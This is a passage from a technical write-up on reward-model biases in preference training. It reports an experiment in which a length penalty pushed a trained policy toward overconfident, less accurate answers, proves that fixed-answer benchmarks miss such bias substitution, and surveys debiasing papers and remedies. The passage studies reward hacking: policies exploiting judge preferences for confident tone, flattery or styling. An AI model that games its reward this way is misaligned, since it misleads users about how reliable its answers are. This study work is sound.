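Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for this effect, in which correcting one bias moves the training pressure onto another feature the reward model favours. To test for it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, with β at 0.02 and four answers per prompt. The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which Wang and colleagues had found to favour triple spaces and invented details. These are the runs mentioned earlier, with length penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens and four random seeds at each setting.

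The policies were then tested on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and open questions (TriviaQA). On the open questions, each policy also output an estimate of how likely its answer was to be right.

| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
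| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the largest penalty, the policy was wrong more often and slightly more confident, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Training without a penalty changed none of these measures much, so the penalty caused the damage. The smaller penalty's results were mostly within chance. The policy did not give in to an objecting user significantly more or less often.

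The suggested mechanism is plausible. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and earlier studies found that reward models score more confident answers higher. But the team did not check whether the reward model's bias toward confidence caused the change in these runs.

Accuracy also fell much more than confidence rose. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points with the largest one, and lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 extra points. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a length penalty can do hidden harm, but weaker evidence that the pressure moved specifically to confidence. A large penalty may instead have disrupted how the model answers open questions. The interval for accuracy at that setting is wide (29% to 52%), which suggests that accuracy fell much more in some seeds than in others.

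In this case, training without the penalty added only 12 tokens to the average answer, so there was little to fix. The smaller penalty more than reversed that growth. A developer who based the penalty on the amount of growth would not have chosen the setting that did the clear damage.

A length penalty might also strengthen other habits that are linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Favouring short answers could therefore favour flattery, although separate yes-or-no verdicts from the same models showed no reliable link with length.

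### Why tests on fixed answers can miss the replacement

A small model shows how a correction can change features it never mentions. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of length, confidence and quality, and these features are normally distributed among the reference policy's answers. If the developer removes the weight a on length, the average of any other feature under the optimal policy changes by

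−(a/β) × covariance of that feature with length

where the covariance is among the reference policy's answers. If short answers tend to sound confident, rewarding length was holding confidence down as a side effect. Once the reward for length is gone, confidence rises, even though the weight on confidence is the same as before.

The next table applies the formula to four reference policies, with a/β equal to 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for every feature. The reward model and the correction are the same in every row.

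| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | The correction works |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | Better answers, with a new bias |
| −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | A new bias and worse answers |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | The correction removed something useful |

A benchmark that scores a fixed set of answers gives the same result in all four cases, because neither the answers nor the reward model has changed. Lamparth and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that no score calculated on fixed answers can always distinguish the four outcomes. Adding answers or features to the benchmark does not help, and neither does knowing the true quality of every answer in it.

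The proof changes the reference policy while keeping the test answers fixed, so it applies directly to public benchmarks, whose answers mostly come from other models. A developer who instead tests on answers from their own reference policy can measure these correlations and partly predict the outcome, at least until training moves the policy far from where it started.

Despite the proof, fixed tests can still help a developer choose which corrections to try, though they cannot confirm that a correction has worked. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) found that ten reward models' benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the answers they selected, and of 0.61 with the results of PPO.

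Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the fall appeared only in the team's own re-test. Twelve measured an improvement in a policy's answers but did not track enough other features to rule out that a new bias had replaced the old one. In the remaining thirteen, the team found no usable measure of quality after training. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

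This does not mean the methods failed. The standard is demanding, and the count may be slightly too strict, since it puts PAR in the last group even though Fu and colleagues compared win rates after training with and without it. But the survey does show that the usual evidence of success, a low correlation with length after a correction, is incomplete.

The proposed remedy is to test the correction on answers produced by optimising against the corrected reward. The developer can get these without a full training run, either by running a short GRPO job or by drawing many answers per prompt and keeping the one with the highest corrected score. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two reference policies from different model families, and comparing length, confidence, flattery and correctness with and without the correction.

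If quality falls, the developer can subtract only a quarter, a half or three quarters of the original correction. If quality improves at one of these strengths, the full correction was too strong. If every strength lowers quality, the feature contained useful information, and weakening the correction will not solve the problem. The test covers only the features that the developer measures, so it could miss, for example, a new preference for refusals if nobody counts them.

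### Setting the scale again

Correcting for a style bias also changes the spread of the rewards. For example, suppose a reward equals quality plus half of length, where quality and length each have a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is 0.5, removing the length term reduces the reward's standard deviation from 1.32 to 1. If their correlation is −0.5, removing the term raises the standard deviation from 0.87 to 1.

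Without normalisation, subtracting the length term doesn't change the weight on quality, so the old c/β favours quality as strongly as before. With group normalisation, when the deviation falls from 1.32 to 1, each remaining part of the reward counts 32% more, including any style preference that the correction missed. The developer would have to raise β by 32% to keep the same balance with the KL penalty.

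Retraining can also change the scale of a reward model's scores. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores on the same answers before and after any correction.

The best scale ratio also changes, because the judge is less biased. Suppose the developer removes the judge's preference for headings in the three-answer example, so bad answers with headings win only 30% of the time. But one in ten of the styled answers has a confident tone instead of headings, and these bad answers still win 65% of the time.

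| Scale ratio | Good plain | Bad with a confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% |
| 7.7 | 76% | 7% |
| 15 | 86% | 12% |
| 50 | 55% | 45% |
| 100 | 9% | 91% |

The best ratio doubles from 7.7 to about 15, and the peak share of good answers rises from 47% to 86%. At higher ratios, though, the remaining bias dominates, as the first one did, so a feature that was too rare to matter before the correction now limits how hard the developer can train.

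### Which remedy to try first

A bounded reward, such as the win probability, is the best place to start. The developer can use it without knowing which styles the judge favours, and it limits how much reward any one style can add. If the judge is more consistent about quality than about style, the log-odds may be better, as the earlier comparison of reward forms showed.

The next step is to choose the scale ratio with a short sweep and a reference judge. If the reference win rate falls, the safest response is to lower the ratio, because this keeps the policy closer to a model whose behaviour the developer already knows. The drawback is that the policy improves less.

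Debiasing comes third because it can help the most but needs the most checking. It is worth the effort when matched pairs show a large bias towards a particular feature and the best ratio still leaves too little improvement. If no ratio in the sweep is safe, debiasing comes first.

Correcting scores or win probabilities, with the correction fitted within prompts, is a sensible first attempt because it takes little work and is easy to reverse. Direction removal is a good alternative if the reward model's internals are accessible. Retraining the reward model takes more work and makes sense when the bias depends on the prompt in ways that a single curve cannot capture. A fixed length penalty is the easiest to add, but it needs a small coefficient and a test of accuracy on open questions before the full run.
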